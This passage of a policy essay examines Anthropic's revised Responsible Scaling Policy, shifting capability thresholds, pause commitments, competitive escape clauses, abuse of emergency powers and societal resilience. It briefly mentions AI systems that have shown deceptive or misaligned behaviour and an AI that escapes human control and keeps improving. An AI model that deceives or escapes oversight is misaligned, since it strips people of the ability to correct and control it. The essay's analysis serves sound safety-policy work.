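| February 2026 | Replaces both with one: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year |
| April 2026 | Changes how to judge whether a model meets it |
| July 2026 | Makes clear that AI which only keeps progress from slowing down does not count |

Some of these changes are sensible, because progress is not accelerating if AI merely makes up for ideas getting harder to find. But a threshold that changes five times in 21 months can't give outsiders much warning, and Anthropic concedes that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

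The February revision also changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. The current one separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, its own plans include security projects, detailed logs of AI development, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop anything. It promises to delay development only if it clearly leads its competitors, or if all of them can show strong safety measures and it can't yet match them.

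Anthropic gives two main reasons for the revision. The first is that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The second reason is that one company may be unable to provide some of the promised safeguards on its own. RAND says the highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

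Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mostly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had doubted that the company would ever pause and the old policy already had an escape clause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive measures. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many other people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word.

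Karnofsky led this revision. He had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, so the outcome is at least consistent with his theory. He had also thought that governments might be able to base regulations on tested commitments within about two years. Those two years have passed, and SB 53 still lets companies set the thresholds.

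The commitments did lead to the stricter protections against weapons misuse that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and has kept. Anthropic could carry out those measures by itself. The promises it weakened were the ones that might have stopped its work or required help from others.

The same revision removed references to cyber operations from the policy. Two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the threat it posed to cybersecurity. The company acted responsibly, but its policy had no trigger for this danger.

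People may also reinterpret a trigger once AI reaches it. *Retroactive if-then commitments* suggests that someone in 2020 might have committed to pausing if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. AI has now shown such behaviour, so the author concludes that companies should pause. That conclusion is slightly hasty, because a model too weak to hurt anyone could have met a trigger written in 2020. But people who now reject their own old trigger should be able to say what they have learned since.

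### Competition

A company that stops alone loses customers and perhaps its influence over the technology, while someone else creates the danger anyway. The 2024 Carnegie Endowment article suggested escape clauses for this reason, and OpenAI adopted one, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). If every company has such a clause, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Anthropic's current policy has a similar gap. It contains no firm promise to delay when several companies are equally advanced and one is careless. That is probably the most dangerous situation, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

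Competition is a strong reason not to rely on voluntary commitments, but a much weaker reason to reject the if-then form. A law that applied the same trigger to every leading developer in a country would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. It would not bind developers abroad, so a pause that seriously set developers back would eventually need an agreement that countries can verify. Monitoring and reporting can start before such an agreement because they slow companies down much less.

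### Abuse of emergency powers

Chan and colleagues warn that if a government can stop AI research, poorly written rules could let it slow every company except one it favours. The government might also declare an emergency to take control of a technology that would help it stay in power.

A precise trigger, tested by an independent body, is harder to abuse than a general emergency power. But precise thresholds go out of date quickly, which was also Anthropic's problem. As a compromise, the law could fix the conditions for a pause and let officials adjust the triggers for reporting and monitoring, where abuse does less damage. A pause could also expire after a few weeks unless a court or the legislature renewed it. A government determined to abuse its powers might still find a way around these limits, and that risk has to be weighed against the benefit.

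### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can withstand an attack or recover from one, for instance because hospitals keep backups and companies check who is ordering DNA. These measures work whether the attacker uses a leading company's model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Nobody has to forecast which capability will arrive, or prove that a model has crossed a threshold, before adopting them.

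The record supports this view. Anthropic did not foresee the importance of cyberattacks when it wrote its policy, and its biology tests could not show whether the danger was real. But the AI-assisted attack on the water utility in Monterrey failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Governments should probably do much more of this kind of work even if they think a fast takeoff is very unlikely.

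But resilience also takes time to build, and in some fields the threat can develop faster. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same AI as attackers, so they have a better chance of keeping up, provided that institutions such as small water utilities can afford the defences. Resilience is also a poor answer to an AI that has escaped human control and keeps improving, because defences that work against this year's model may fail against the next. A trigger that delays such a model by a few months would give people time to strengthen their defences, so triggers and resilience are largely compatible, though they compete for money and attention.
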